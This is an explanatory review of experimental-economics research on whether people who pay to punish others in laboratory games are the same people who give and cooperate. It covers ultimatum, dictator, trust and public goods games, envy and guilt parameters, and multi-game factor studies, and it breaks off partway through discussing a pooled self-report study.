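# Costly punishment, negative reciprocity and spite as traits separate from generosity and cooperation

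## The games, the behaviours and the claim that they form one trait

Costly punishment means paying to reduce another person's payoff after seeing what that person did. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the early 1980s in small laboratory games played for real money, and they use the same family of games to measure generosity and cooperation. An influential theory long held that all these behaviours reflect one disposition, so the people who share and contribute would also pay to punish those who don't. But most studies that measure both kinds of behaviour in the same people find little or no connection between them.

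Suppose Anna receives $10 from an experimenter and gives $5 of it to a stranger she will never meet. A week later, in a different game, another stranger short-changes her, and she pays $3 of her own money to destroy $9 of his. If a few hundred people played both games, would those who gave half in the first pay to destroy money in the second more often than the rest, less often, or about as often?

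### The games

Most of the evidence comes from a few games, which are usually anonymous and often one-shot, meaning that the players meet only once. Fehr and Charness (2023) explain in their review, *Social Preferences*, that this setting removes reputation and the hope of later favours, so a player who gives up money must have some other motive.

In a dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give a passive recipient. The dictator earns the most by giving nothing. Fehr and Charness put the typical transfer at around 20 percent, or $2.

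In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split of the $10 and a responder accepts or rejects it. Both receive their shares if she accepts and nothing if she rejects. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, yet many responders, in societies around the world, reject uneven offers. Proposers often anticipate this, and on average they offer roughly 40 percent. A generous proposal is therefore hard to interpret, because the proposer may only fear rejection. Dictator transfers are a cleaner measure of giving because the recipient cannot reject them.

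In a trust game, an investor and a trustee each start with, for example, $10. The investor sends any part of her money, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. If she sends all $10, he holds $40. He can keep it all, or send back $20 so that each ends with twice the starting amount. In the original experiment, according to EconPort's *Students / Subjects*, 30 of 32 investors sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 trustees whose investor had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent. Returning money in this game is the standard measure of positive reciprocity, the willingness to give something up to benefit people who have been kind.

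Public goods games extend the problem to a group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens. Each token contributed to a common project pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group as a whole gains. Each member ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the free rider with 44.

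In the version with punishment, members see what the others contributed and can then spend tokens to reduce another member's earnings by three tokens for each one spent. If one of the three contributors spends 4 tokens on the free rider, she drops from 24 to 20 and he drops from 44 to 32. She gains nothing immediately. However, Herrmann and colleagues kept the same groups together for ten rounds, so a punisher could hope that the free rider would contribute more in the next round, which is not possible in a one-shot version.

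The last game adds an observer. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004), a dictator has 100 points, a recipient has none, and a third player with 50 points watches. The third player can spend points to take away three times as many from the dictator. Almost two-thirds of third parties punished dictators who shared less than half. When a dictator gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which removed 42 and left the dictator with 58. That was still 8 points more than a dictator kept by giving half and going unpunished.

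### Names for acts and names for motives

Experimenters can observe acts such as giving, costly punishment and antisocial punishment, but they have to infer motives such as negative reciprocity and spite. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from assuming a motive from an act.

Giving is a transfer to someone else without material return. Costly punishment is second-party when the act affected the punisher, and third-party when the punisher is an unaffected observer. Many papers call it "altruistic punishment". To test whether that adjective fits, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, recruited people with a record of extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory. These people rejected unfair ultimatum offers no more often than a comparison group did, and the researchers recommended the word "costly" instead.

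Antisocial punishment is the punishment of someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Negative reciprocity is the willingness to bear a cost to harm those who have been unkind. Spite is valuing another's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This definition is broader than that of Fehr and Charness, who call a person "spiteful" only if that person values the other's payoff negatively whether ahead or behind. Spite is hard to distinguish in practice from relative-payoff concern, which is caring about the gap between one's own payoff and another's as well as about one's own payoff. A person who wants a smaller gap and a person who wants the other to lose will often pay for the same deduction.

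Here are five acts with their names and the likelier motives.

| Act | Name | Motives that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A dictator hands $5 of her $10 to a stranger | Giving | Concern for the stranger, or a liking for equal shares |
| An investor sends $10, gets nothing back, and pays $3 to destroy $9 of the trustee's money | Second-party punishment | Negative reciprocity, relative-payoff concern or spite |
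| An observer with 50 points spends 10 to take 30 from a dictator who shared nothing | Third-party punishment | Anger at a broken norm, or dislike of having less than the dictator |
| A group member who contributed 5 tokens pays to punish one who contributed 20 | Antisocial punishment | Revenge for earlier punishment, or spite |
| A player pays $1 to destroy $3 of a stranger's money before the stranger has done anything | Harm without provocation | Spite or relative-payoff concern |

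Antisocial punishment is often less malicious than it looks. Some of it is negative reciprocity, in which people retaliate against whoever they guess has punished them. Herrmann and colleagues found that people did more antisocial punishment after a round in which they had been punished themselves. These people did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects.

Strictly defined, reciprocity means hitting back at people who were unkind to you, so it does not explain third-party punishment, where the dictator has done nothing to the observer. Observers who punish either take offence on behalf of others or mind that the dictator is richer than they are. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, a dictator who shares less than half also ends up with more than the observer, so either explanation fits.

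### One rejection, several readings

Rejecting a low ultimatum offer is the most common measure of costly punishment and also the most ambiguous. A responder who turns down €4 out of €20 gives up €4 and the proposer loses €16, which is costly punishment by definition. Any of four motives could lead her to reject: she may be defending a norm of fair shares, paying back an insult, unable to stand having less than the proposer, or simply enjoying his loss.

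Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, tried to distinguish fair-minded from spiteful punishers by having the same people play both the Ultimatum Game and the Dictator Game. They visited a representative sample of 754 adults from one city at home, then repeated the study with 623 first-year students in a laboratory. Each responder said in advance which splits of €20 she would accept. They reasoned that a fair-minded person would reject unequal offers and split equally as dictator, while a spiteful person would reject them and give nothing. A person who cared only about money would also give nothing, but would accept any positive offer.

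About 45 percent of the city sample and 19 percent of the students rejected every offer below an equal split. Dictators who gave half and dictators who gave nothing were about equally likely to reject, and both groups rejected more often than those who gave something between nothing and half. Among the rejecters, 70 percent in the city and 72 percent of the students gave half as dictators, while 17 and 15 percent gave nothing, because dictators who gave half were more numerous in both samples.

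Someone who rejects an offer and also makes a zero transfer may not be spiteful, though Brañas-Garza and colleagues call this pairing "an unequivocal symptom of competitive spite". A negative reciprocator without generosity, who never gives unprompted but strikes back when a proposer treats her badly, would make the same two choices. The dispute is over whether many such people exist.

The same difficulty affects *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, a 2017 study of 453 people. Those who rejected at least one unfair offer scored no higher on an index of prosocial behaviour than those who rejected none. The 263 rejecters averaged close to zero, the overall mean, but they included two quite different groups. The 144 who also punished as third parties averaged 0.35, which leaves the other 119 at roughly −0.33. The study labels the low scorers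 "spiteful punishers", though a person who punishes only on her own behalf is not necessarily spiteful.

In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) asked participants about their choices afterwards and interpreted rejection as a way of refusing an inferior status. On this account, the responder rejects the offer to avoid being placed below the proposer, and the proposer's loss is a side effect.

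### Strong reciprocity

The theory of strong reciprocity combines generosity and punishment in one predisposition. Gintis, Bowles and colleagues (2003), in *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans*, define strong reciprocity as a predisposition to cooperate with others and to punish those who violate norms of cooperation, at personal cost, even when nobody could plausibly expect to recover that cost. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, say that strong reciprocators obey the norm and punish its violators.

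The expectation that the same people will both cooperate and punish comes from theories of how large groups of unrelated people keep cooperating. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they expect others to. Once they notice free riders they stop, and contributions fall. Punishment can prevent this, but it costs the punisher something, while everybody in the group benefits from the free rider's improved behaviour. Punishing is therefore a second-order contribution to the group. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, spell out the inference that a person who refuses to make the first contribution should also refuse to make the second. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) likewise adds the two costs together, since strong reciprocators contribute more than selfish types and also pay to punish free riders.

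Formal models adopted the assumption. In several economic models of reciprocity, as Weber and colleagues point out, each person has a single number for how much reciprocity matters to her. If it is zero, she neither cooperates nor punishes in a one-shot game, and she will consider either only if it is above zero. These models therefore cannot describe a person who punishes but would never cooperate. Models of inequality aversion can have two numbers, one for the dislike of being behind (envy) and one for the dislike of being ahead (guilt), but in these too a person who cares only about her own money neither cooperates nor punishes.

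Evolutionary models explicitly assumed that only cooperators punish. Their populations contain selfish agents, cooperators who never punish, and strong reciprocators, who both cooperate and punish. *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (Bowles and Gintis, 2003) used agent-based simulations to show that strong reciprocators could spread from small numbers and that all three types could persist together. Models of this kind leave out agents who punish but don't cooperate, so they can't show that such agents would die out.

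In public goods games with punishment, high contributors did most of the punishing, which seemed to support the theory. Weber and colleagues explain that this support is weaker than it looks, because contributions in such a game depend on fear of punishment and expectations about others as well as on disposition. A selfish player who expects punishment may contribute a lot, while a willing cooperator who expects others to contribute little may contribute nothing. Sorting people by what they contributed under threat of punishment therefore misclassifies some of them.

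Some people may cooperate without hope of gain, and some may punish without hope of gain, but they need not be the same people. The explanation of cooperation does not require them to be, because a free rider who fears a deduction will contribute regardless of who imposes it. Yamagishi and colleagues tested whether they are the same people across several games and found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and prosocial behaviour.

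### Correlation, factors and dissociation

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. It is positive if generous dictators reject low offers more often than stingy ones, and zero if generosity doesn't help predict rejection. But a correlation of zero doesn't prove that generosity and rejection are unrelated, because the usual coefficient measures only straight-line relationships. In the city and student samples of Brañas-Garza and colleagues, rejection was more common at both ends of the generosity scale than in the middle. A U-shaped pattern like this can produce a coefficient close to zero even though giving helps predict punishing.

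When a study includes many games, researchers look for factors, which are unobserved dimensions inferred from correlated measures. A psychologist might infer verbal ability this way from vocabulary, spelling and reading scores. A measure's loading is how strongly it depends on the factor. In the simplest case, with one factor and standardised scores, the expected correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. If dictator giving has a loading of 0.7 and returning money in a trust game has a loading of 0.6, the two should correlate at 0.42. If costly punishment belonged to the same factor with a loading of 0.5, it should correlate at 0.35 with giving and at 0.30 with returning. Strong reciprocity predicts a single factor with positive loadings for all three measures. Correlations near zero between punishment and the other two would count against it.

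Low correlations between punishment and giving would not be enough to show that they are separate traits, because one choice in one game is a noisy measure of a person, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Correlations between different kinds of punishment help to test this explanation. If people who reject low offers also punish free riders, and neither behaviour correlates with giving, then noise is a poor explanation for the low correlations with giving.

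Two behaviours dissociate when they vary independently across individuals, or when some cause changes one and not the other. A study of several hundred people could test for the first kind of dissociation. *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* provides an example of the second. In that game, one player can see what the partner did before choosing whether to cooperate. The study used a statistical model to separate a general readiness to cooperate from reciprocity, the part that depends on the partner's earlier behaviour. Partners with smiling faces rather than angry ones raised the general readiness but did not change reciprocity.

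Neither form of independence implies the other. If the price of a deduction tripled, people would probably punish less while dictators gave as much as before, but the most generous people could still be the ones who punish most at either price. Larger stakes might reduce both giving and punishing in everyone, even if the people who give most are not the ones who punish most. Strong reciprocity is a claim about which individuals do what, so independence across individuals is the most direct evidence against it. Manipulations are more relevant to whether the two behaviours share a mechanism.

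## Envy and guilt in models of individual preferences

Economists often describe a person's preferences with a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how much she wants it. If one number in the formula governs paying to punish and another governs giving, we can ask whether people with a high value of one also tend to have a high value of the other. The most cited formula of this kind comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*. With two players it is

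U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. The envy parameter α is the utility she loses for each dollar by which she is behind. The guilt parameter β is the utility she loses for each dollar by which she is ahead. A player with zero for both cares only about her own money.

α determines how much she will pay to punish. Suppose she is well behind and can spend $1 to destroy $3 of the other player's money. The gap shrinks by $2, which is worth 2α to her, so she pays if α is above 0.5. If her dollar destroyed only $2, she would pay only with an α above 1.

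β determines how much she will give. When she is ahead, handing over $1 shrinks the gap by $2, so she gives if β is above 0.5 and goes on giving until the two are equal. With a lower β she gives nothing. This is too stark, since many dictators give something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the problem and point out that a curved version of the guilt term would solve it.

### How to measure α and β

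A responder's lowest acceptable offer reveals her α. Let s be her share of the pie, so that the proposer keeps 1 − s and she is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting gives her a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives her zero. At the lowest share she would accept, the two are equal, which means that

α = s / (1 − 2s)

If she accepts 30 percent of the pie but nothing less, her α is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The value rises steeply as the threshold s approaches one half, from 0.33 at 20 percent to 2 at 40 percent and 4.5 at 45 percent. For someone who insists on an equal split, the game gives only a lower bound on α.

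Proposers' offers are a poor guide to β because fear of rejection also drives them. An ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, therefore gave dictators a list of choices between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing, written (20, 0), and an equal outcome (x, x), with x running from £0 to £20. A dictator who is indifferent between the two has 20 − 20β = x, so

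β = 1 − x / 20

Someone who is indifferent at x = 12 would give up £8 for equality, and her β is 0.4.

### Which models predict a link

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β for every person, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. This assumption doesn't require α and β to correlate across people. If everyone's α lay between 1 and 4 and everyone's β between 0 and 0.6, it would hold whatever the correlation. Where the ranges overlap, the assumption raises the correlation somewhat, because it rules out combinations such as a β of 0.6 with an α of 0.2.

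Fehr and Schmidt believed that envy (α) and guilt (β) were positively correlated, and in one calculation they assumed a perfect correlation. Their explanation for high contributions in public goods games with punishment relies on people who have enough guilt to contribute when others do and enough envy to punish those who don't. With a perfect correlation, 61 percent of randomly drawn groups of four contain enough such people to sustain full cooperation. If the same values of α and β were independent, the figure would be only about 24 percent. The utility function works with any correlation, but this explanation of cooperation is much weaker without a positive one.

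Reciprocity models start from how people have been treated. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, as Fehr and Schmidt describe it, people want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them. Several later models have roughly this form:

U = own money + ρ × (kindness received) × (kindness returned)

Here ρ is the single reciprocity number mentioned earlier. If someone has treated her unkindly, the kindness received is negative, and she can make the product positive only by being unkind in return. A large ρ therefore makes her both repay favours and retaliate, so people who show more positive reciprocity should also show more negative reciprocity.

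That prediction is narrower than strong reciprocity. In a dictator game, the recipient has done nothing kind or unkind, so ρ does not affect how much the dictator gives. David Levine's model also uses a single number, but that number measures how altruistic or spiteful a person is.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) describes two studies that added two reciprocity parameters to α and β, one for responses to kind acts and one for responses to unkind acts. These models can therefore represent a person who repays every favour but never retaliates, or the reverse.

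### Four games with the same people

Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing their model by having the same people play several games, estimating each person's parameters from one game and checking whether those parameters predict the person's behaviour in the others. Blanco and colleagues ran such a test in 2005 with 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London. They dropped eleven whose answers did not yield a unique value for α or β, which left 61.

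Everyone played an ultimatum game, the modified dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a two-person public goods game, taking both roles where the roles differed. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got £10 if both defected and £14 if both cooperated, while a lone defector got £17 and left the cooperator with £7. In the public goods game, each player had £10, and every pound contributed paid 70p to each player. Nobody learned what the others had done until the end, when the experimenters picked one game at random and paid the players what they had earned in it.

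The correlation between α and β was −0.03 (p = 0.82). People with a high α had high, middling or low β, and 23 of the 61 people had a β above their α, although the model assumes that β never exceeds α. With so few people the estimate is imprecise, and it is compatible with a true correlation of 0.2 but not with a strong positive one.

Blanco and colleagues then used each person's α and β to predict that person's other decisions. For each prediction, they checked whether it matched roughly how many people made the choice and whether it correctly identified which people made it.

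| Decision | Prediction | Totals | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | People with β above 0.5 offer half | 33 had such a β; 29 people offered half | 18 of the 33 offered half, and so did 11 of 26 with a lower β |
| Public goods contribution | People with β below 0.3 contribute nothing | 20 had such a β; 17 people contributed nothing | 7 of the 20 contributed nothing, and so did 10 of the other 41 |
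| First move in the prisoner's dilemma | People with α below 0.52 cooperate, if they judge others correctly | 30 had such an α; 21 people cooperated | 10 of the 30 cooperated, and so did 11 of the other 31 |
| Second move after the partner cooperated | People with β below 0.3 defect and the rest cooperate | 20 had such a β; 38 people defected | 16 of the 20 defected, against 22 of the other 41 |

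For offers, contributions and first moves, the totals did not differ significantly from the model's predictions, but knowing a person's α or β barely helped to predict their choice. If each game had been run with different people, these results would have counted as successes for the model. In the second move of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, far more people defected than the model predicts, although those with a high β were more likely to cooperate (a correlation of 0.34).

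The correlations between decisions are more direct evidence on whether punishers are also cooperators. Rejection thresholds had a correlation of 0.07 with public goods contributions, −0.03 with cooperating as first mover and 0.19 with cooperating after the partner had cooperated, and none of these was significant. The last correlation is the most relevant to models with a single ρ, because it relates repaying unkindness to repaying kindness. It is lower than one would expect from such a model, but 61 people are too few to rule out a moderate link.

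Noise alone probably does not explain these low figures, because cooperation after a partner's cooperation correlated with contributions (0.41), first-mover cooperation (0.43) and ultimatum offers (0.49). The rejection threshold did correlate with one decision, the person's own ultimatum offer (0.40), but Blanco and colleagues' explanation is that people who would reject a low offer tend to expect others to reject it too, so they offer more.

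One result supports strong reciprocity. Eleven people were uncooperative on all four measures. They did not offer an equal split, defected in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed less than half. Their rejection thresholds were significantly lower than everyone else's. Nine people were cooperative on all four measures, and their thresholds were higher, though not significantly. Blanco and colleagues suggest that such people may follow a norm of cooperating and demanding cooperation from others. But some of the difference in thresholds may arise because people were grouped partly by their ultimatum offers, which already correlate with thresholds because of expectations.

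### Later estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. Across the 140 pairs in which a study estimated both, the correlation was 0.04 (p = 0.63). Most of the estimates are averages for whole samples, so this result shows that samples with a high average α don't tend to have a high average β. It provides little evidence about whether the two are separate traits in individuals. Five studies besides that of Blanco and colleagues are more relevant, and according to Nunnari and Pozzi they also suggest little or no correlation.

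Most estimates of envy (α) and guilt (β) come from students, and the correlation between the two could be different in the wider population. Fehr and Charness review experiments in which people choose between an equal split and various unequal ones. They class a person as inequality-averse if she has both envy and guilt, meaning that she values the other person's money negatively when she is behind and positively when she is ahead. Only 7 to 12 percent of people in the student samples fit this description, compared with 23 to 68 percent in samples of the general population. Altruists, who never value the other person's money negatively, made up 28 to 50 percent of the student samples. The larger share of inequality-averse people in the general population doesn't show that the correlation is different there, because two traits can both be common and still vary independently.

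Diaz, Houser and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction*, measured envy and guilt without asking anyone to give up money. Each participant rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how satisfied she would be with each of 21 outcomes in which she received $20 and another participant received between $10 and $30. Satisfaction peaked at equality for 76 percent of participants, envy was at least as strong as guilt for 86 percent, and both were true for 65 percent.

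The assumption that α is at least as large as β fits these ratings much better than it fits the choices at Royal Holloway. Diaz and colleagues argue that games distort estimates of both parameters: ultimatum rejections overstate envy because they include retaliation, and dictator choices may overstate guilt because people follow a norm of sharing. The ratings avoid this problem, since nobody has treated the participant badly and her answers don't affect anyone's pay. But that also limits them as evidence on punishment, because a person may dislike earning $20 while someone else earns $30 and still be unwilling to spend any money to change it.

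### Envy, anger or principle

The formula for α assumes that the responder rejects because of the gap. If she rejects because the proposer insulted her, the formula still produces an α, but it measures negative reciprocity. Fehr and Schmidt say that their parameters can stand for a dislike of inequality or for a response to other people's intentions.

Envy and anger both seem to contribute to rejections. Fehr and Schmidt cite a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which a random device made some of the offers. Some responders rejected unequal offers from the device, even though there was nobody to be angry with, but they demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer. Diaz and colleagues cite studies in which responders accepted low offers more often if they could first send the proposer an angry message or take time to cool off. Neither the message nor the delay changes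 the money at stake, so pure envy cannot explain the difference. The impunity game, in which a rejection costs the proposer nothing, is a related test.

The comparison across studies supports the same conclusion. Nunnari and Pozzi found an average α of 0.63 in games where both players' decisions affect the outcome and 0.12 where one person chooses between allocations. The medians were 0.30 and −0.07. A negative α means being glad when someone richer gains. The studies differ in other ways, but much of the envy inferred from rejections is probably retaliation.

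Moral concern could also affect which offers people reject. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) added it to the Fehr–Schmidt formula by having a player give some weight to what she would earn if everyone acted as she does. They proved that in this model a person rejects positive offers if and only if her α is above zero. Moral concern alone never leads to rejection, because nobody would earn anything if everyone rejected the offers that they themselves made. But when α is small and positive, greater moral concern raises the rejection threshold, because it shifts weight away from the player's own earnings and the money she loses by rejecting matters less to her.

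They call a positive α "spite", although a person with a positive α may be happy for others to gain when she is ahead. More importantly, their model has no term for anger or retaliation. In the model, only α can make a person turn down money, so the proof cannot show that real responders are envious rather than angry. The model also leaves out other kinds of principle, such as a rule against accepting unfair treatment.

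When Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe fitted the model to existing experimental data and allowed for three types of people, two types rejected positive offers. One of these gave nothing as dictator and the other gave a substantial share. The predicted thresholds were well below those seen in earlier experiments, so the authors treat this result as qualitative. Still, it resembles the U-shaped pattern that Brañas-Garza and colleagues found.

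This makes the correlation of −0.03 between α and β harder to interpret. Rejection may have nothing to do with generosity in anyone. Or, as in that U-shaped pattern, generous people who reject on principle may offset ungenerous people who reject because they can't bear to have less. We can't tell which is true from one rejection threshold per person. It would help to know whether each person also punishes on behalf of strangers, or pays to harm someone who has done nothing to her.

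## Many games played by the same people

Several research teams have had the same people play a set of games, some measuring cooperation and others measuring punishment. The players' choices usually form two clusters, whereas strong reciprocity predicts one. People who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others, and people who punish in one game tend to punish in others, but the two tendencies are largely unrelated.

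### The cooperative phenotype

In the best-known of these studies, *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014), Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand collected decisions from over 1,400 people. They measured cooperation with a dictator game, a trust game and a public goods game. To measure punishment, they let people reject low ultimatum offers, pay to punish a partner who had defected in a prisoner's dilemma, and pay as observers to punish someone who had taken money from another player. The cooperative choices were positively correlated and formed a single factor, which they called the cooperative phenotype. Punishment formed a second factor, unrelated to the first.

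Cooperation was also fairly stable over 124 days. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) reports that the Americans who had given nothing in both the dictator game and the public goods game cooperated at an average rate of 21 percent in the later round. The rate was about 50 percent for those who had given part of their money and about 60 percent for those who had given all of it. In Norway, where the two rounds were about four months apart, the least cooperative group later averaged 30 percent, and the other two groups had rates similar to the Americans'.

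The Norwegian evidence on punishment is much thinner. Over 5,000 people played the dictator game, but only 243 have a recorded punishment decision, and it wasn't costly punishment because punishing cost them nothing. They chose how much to take from whoever had kept the most in a randomly drawn group of three. Their punishment correlated at 0.04 with giving in an earlier dictator game, 0.05 with public goods contributions and 0.04 with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Because the samples are small, each figure could be off by 0.13 to 0.20 in either direction. Punishment correlated more strongly, at 0.27, with giving in the same game. Reigstad and colleagues suggest that people who punish expect others to punish too, so they share more to protect themselves.

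A better replication comes from New Zealand. For *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023), Claessens, Sibley and colleagues had 991 people play versions of the same six games online, live with other participants and for real money. They preregistered a prediction of two factors and found them. The correlations between punishment decisions ranged from 0.11 to 0.49, and most of those between cooperation decisions ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Most correlations between punishment and cooperation decisions were negative or not significant.

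Claessens and colleagues also had questionnaire scores for social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. People with high scores cooperated less (standardised coefficient −0.24) and punished slightly more (0.13). They were more likely to punish cooperators as well as defectors. These effects are small, but if punishers were mostly cooperators defending a norm, one would expect people with high scores to punish less. Claessens and colleagues suggest that punishment in anonymous one-shot games may reflect a competitive wish to come out ahead of others.

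### Twelve measures and two factors

In Leipzig, Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017), in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, used a wider set of games with 198 people. They dropped three measures from their final analysis. One was a coordination game that had little to do with either factor. The other two were a game about entering a risky market-like contest and a "money burning" game, in which people could pay to destroy others' earnings, and their loadings changed with the experimental condition. The twelve that remained had these loadings:

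| Measure | Cooperation factor | Punishment factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sending money in a trust game | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Returning money in a trust game | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Donating to charity | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| Giving in a dictator game | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Size of ultimatum offers | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Contributing to a public good | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Restraint in taking from a shared resource | 0.48 | 0.06 |
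| Helping another player through a virtual maze | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Second-party punishment | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| Third-party punishment | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Rejecting ultimatum offers | −0.05 | 0.59 |
| Rejecting offers in an impunity game | 0.02 | 0.44 |

With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation that the model implies between two measures is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. For dictator giving and second-party punishment, this is 0.60 × (−0.05) + 0.04 × 0.84, which is almost exactly zero. For returning money and dictator giving it is about 0.36, and for second-party and third-party punishment about 0.62. Chierchia and colleagues first used a method that lets the factors correlate, and the correlation was below 0.04.

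The two factors account for only 33 percent of the variation in the twelve measures, so most of what people do in any one game is specific to that game or random. The number of factors was also partly a matter of judgement. Three statistical criteria supported two factors and three others supported three. Chierchia and colleagues kept two because the third explained only another 5 percent of the variation and earlier studies had found two.

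The last row of the table shows that people who rejected offers in the impunity game also tended to punish in the other games, even though rejecting an offer in the impunity game costs the proposer nothing. The second factor may therefore partly measure a refusal to go along with unfair treatment, whether or not refusing hurts the other player.

Chierchia and colleagues built on earlier studies, including *The Structure of Human Prosociality* (2016), in which Böckler, Tusche and Singer also found that altruistic choices and the punishment of norm violations formed separate factors. The 2016 study included questionnaires as well as games, and the self-reports formed a further factor largely independent of how people played.

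### Raising cooperation without raising punishment

Chierchia and colleagues also tested whether they could change one factor without changing the other. They told one group of participants that they would soon spend ten minutes with a litter of puppies in training as therapy dogs. Another group took a bogus personality test and were told that they had been chosen to direct a group project, in which their evaluations would determine their subordinates' pay. The control group expected to read a text aloud. Everyone then played the games while waiting for these activities, which never took place.

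The puppies made people feel more caring, and the promotion made them feel more powerful. The care group scored 0.47 higher than the control group on cooperation, where one unit is roughly one standard deviation. It scored 0.23 lower on punishment, but that difference wasn't significant (95 percent interval −0.60 to 0.13). Even the top of that interval is well below the 0.47 increase in cooperation. If caring had strengthened a single disposition to cooperate and punish, both scores should have gone up.

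The evidence on power is weaker. The power group punished more than the care group, by 0.36, but this difference was only just significant, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The difference was 0.66 among men and 0.06 among women, but the sample was too small to establish that men and women really differed. Being put in charge also made people more afraid, but the main results didn't change when the analysis adjusted for fear and happiness, or when it left out people who had guessed why the study used puppies.

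### A representative sample of Americans

People who sign up for experiments may be unusual. *Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) measured 21 economic behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, whose payments depended on their choices. To measure punishment, it had participants observe a trust game in which the investor sent all her money and the trustee returned nothing. Each participant could spend points to punish the trustee, and points from a separate stock to punish the investor. Both are third-party punishment, but *Econographics* calls punishing the investor "anti-social", since all she had done was trust someone.

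Neither kind was related to generosity. The standard errors of these correlations are between 0.04 and 0.06.

| | Giving as dictator | Sending money as investor | Returning money after a small transfer | Returning money after a large transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing the trustee | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Punishing the investor | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Punishing the trustee correlated with punishing the investor at 0.43, and the four generous behaviours correlated with one another at 0.34 to 0.86. About two-thirds of people punished the trustee. About a third punished the investor, and nearly all of them also punished the trustee. Punishing both the trustee who cheated and the investor who was cheated is hard to explain as norm enforcement, though some of these people may have misunderstood the task. People with lower cognitive ability punished more.

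Chapman and colleagues also measured how much money people would give up to avoid having more than another person, and how much to avoid having less. These measures correspond roughly to guilt (β) and envy (α). They correlated at 0.26, while Blanco and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.03 among their 61 participants. The two dislikes may well be somewhat related in the general population.

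That still doesn't connect generosity with punishment. People who disliked having more than others gave more as dictators (0.25), while people who disliked having less did not (−0.04), and neither dislike predicted punishing the trustee. Disliking having less did predict punishing the investor (0.22). Envy can hardly be the reason, because the investor had just lost everything, but a more general liking for being ahead of others might explain it.

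### What people report about themselves

The review *Punishment* lists several results from games that count against the idea that punishers are cooperators. For example, Yamagishi and colleagues found in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* that rejecting unfair offers was unrelated to cooperative behavior, including repaying trust, and Weber and colleagues found that free riders punished as much as cooperators in a one-shot public goods game. But Egloff, Richter and Schmukle (2013) pointed out in *Need for conclusive evidence that positive and negative reciprocity are unrelated* that it takes a large sample to show that two traits are unrelated. Questionnaires can reach far more people than games, and in the large German survey they used, the correlation between self-reported positive and negative reciprocity was 0.002.

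This result is stronger evidence than it may seem, because some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, which would tend to produce a positive correlation even between unrelated traits.

The Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues ran in dozens of countries, also has separate questions on positive and negative reciprocity. As Reigstad and colleagues note, Falk's team found correlations across countries between altruism, trust and reciprocity. But correlations between national averages are weak evidence about individuals, and it is not clear how well people's answers predict what they do. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023), in *The Preference Survey Module*, tested this in Tehran by comparing survey answers with behaviour in the corresponding games. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, cite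 work by both Falk and Kosfeld in which answers to survey questions on punishment corresponded only weakly to punishment in games.

Binder and colleagues' own results don't fit any side's view well. They pooled 22 studies in which 5,806 Germans and Americans answered questions about their own helping, punishing and moral courage, meaning openly confronting authorities or superiors. The statements about punishing included discreetly getting back at someone who exploits the community and looking for allies against someone who demands special privileges.

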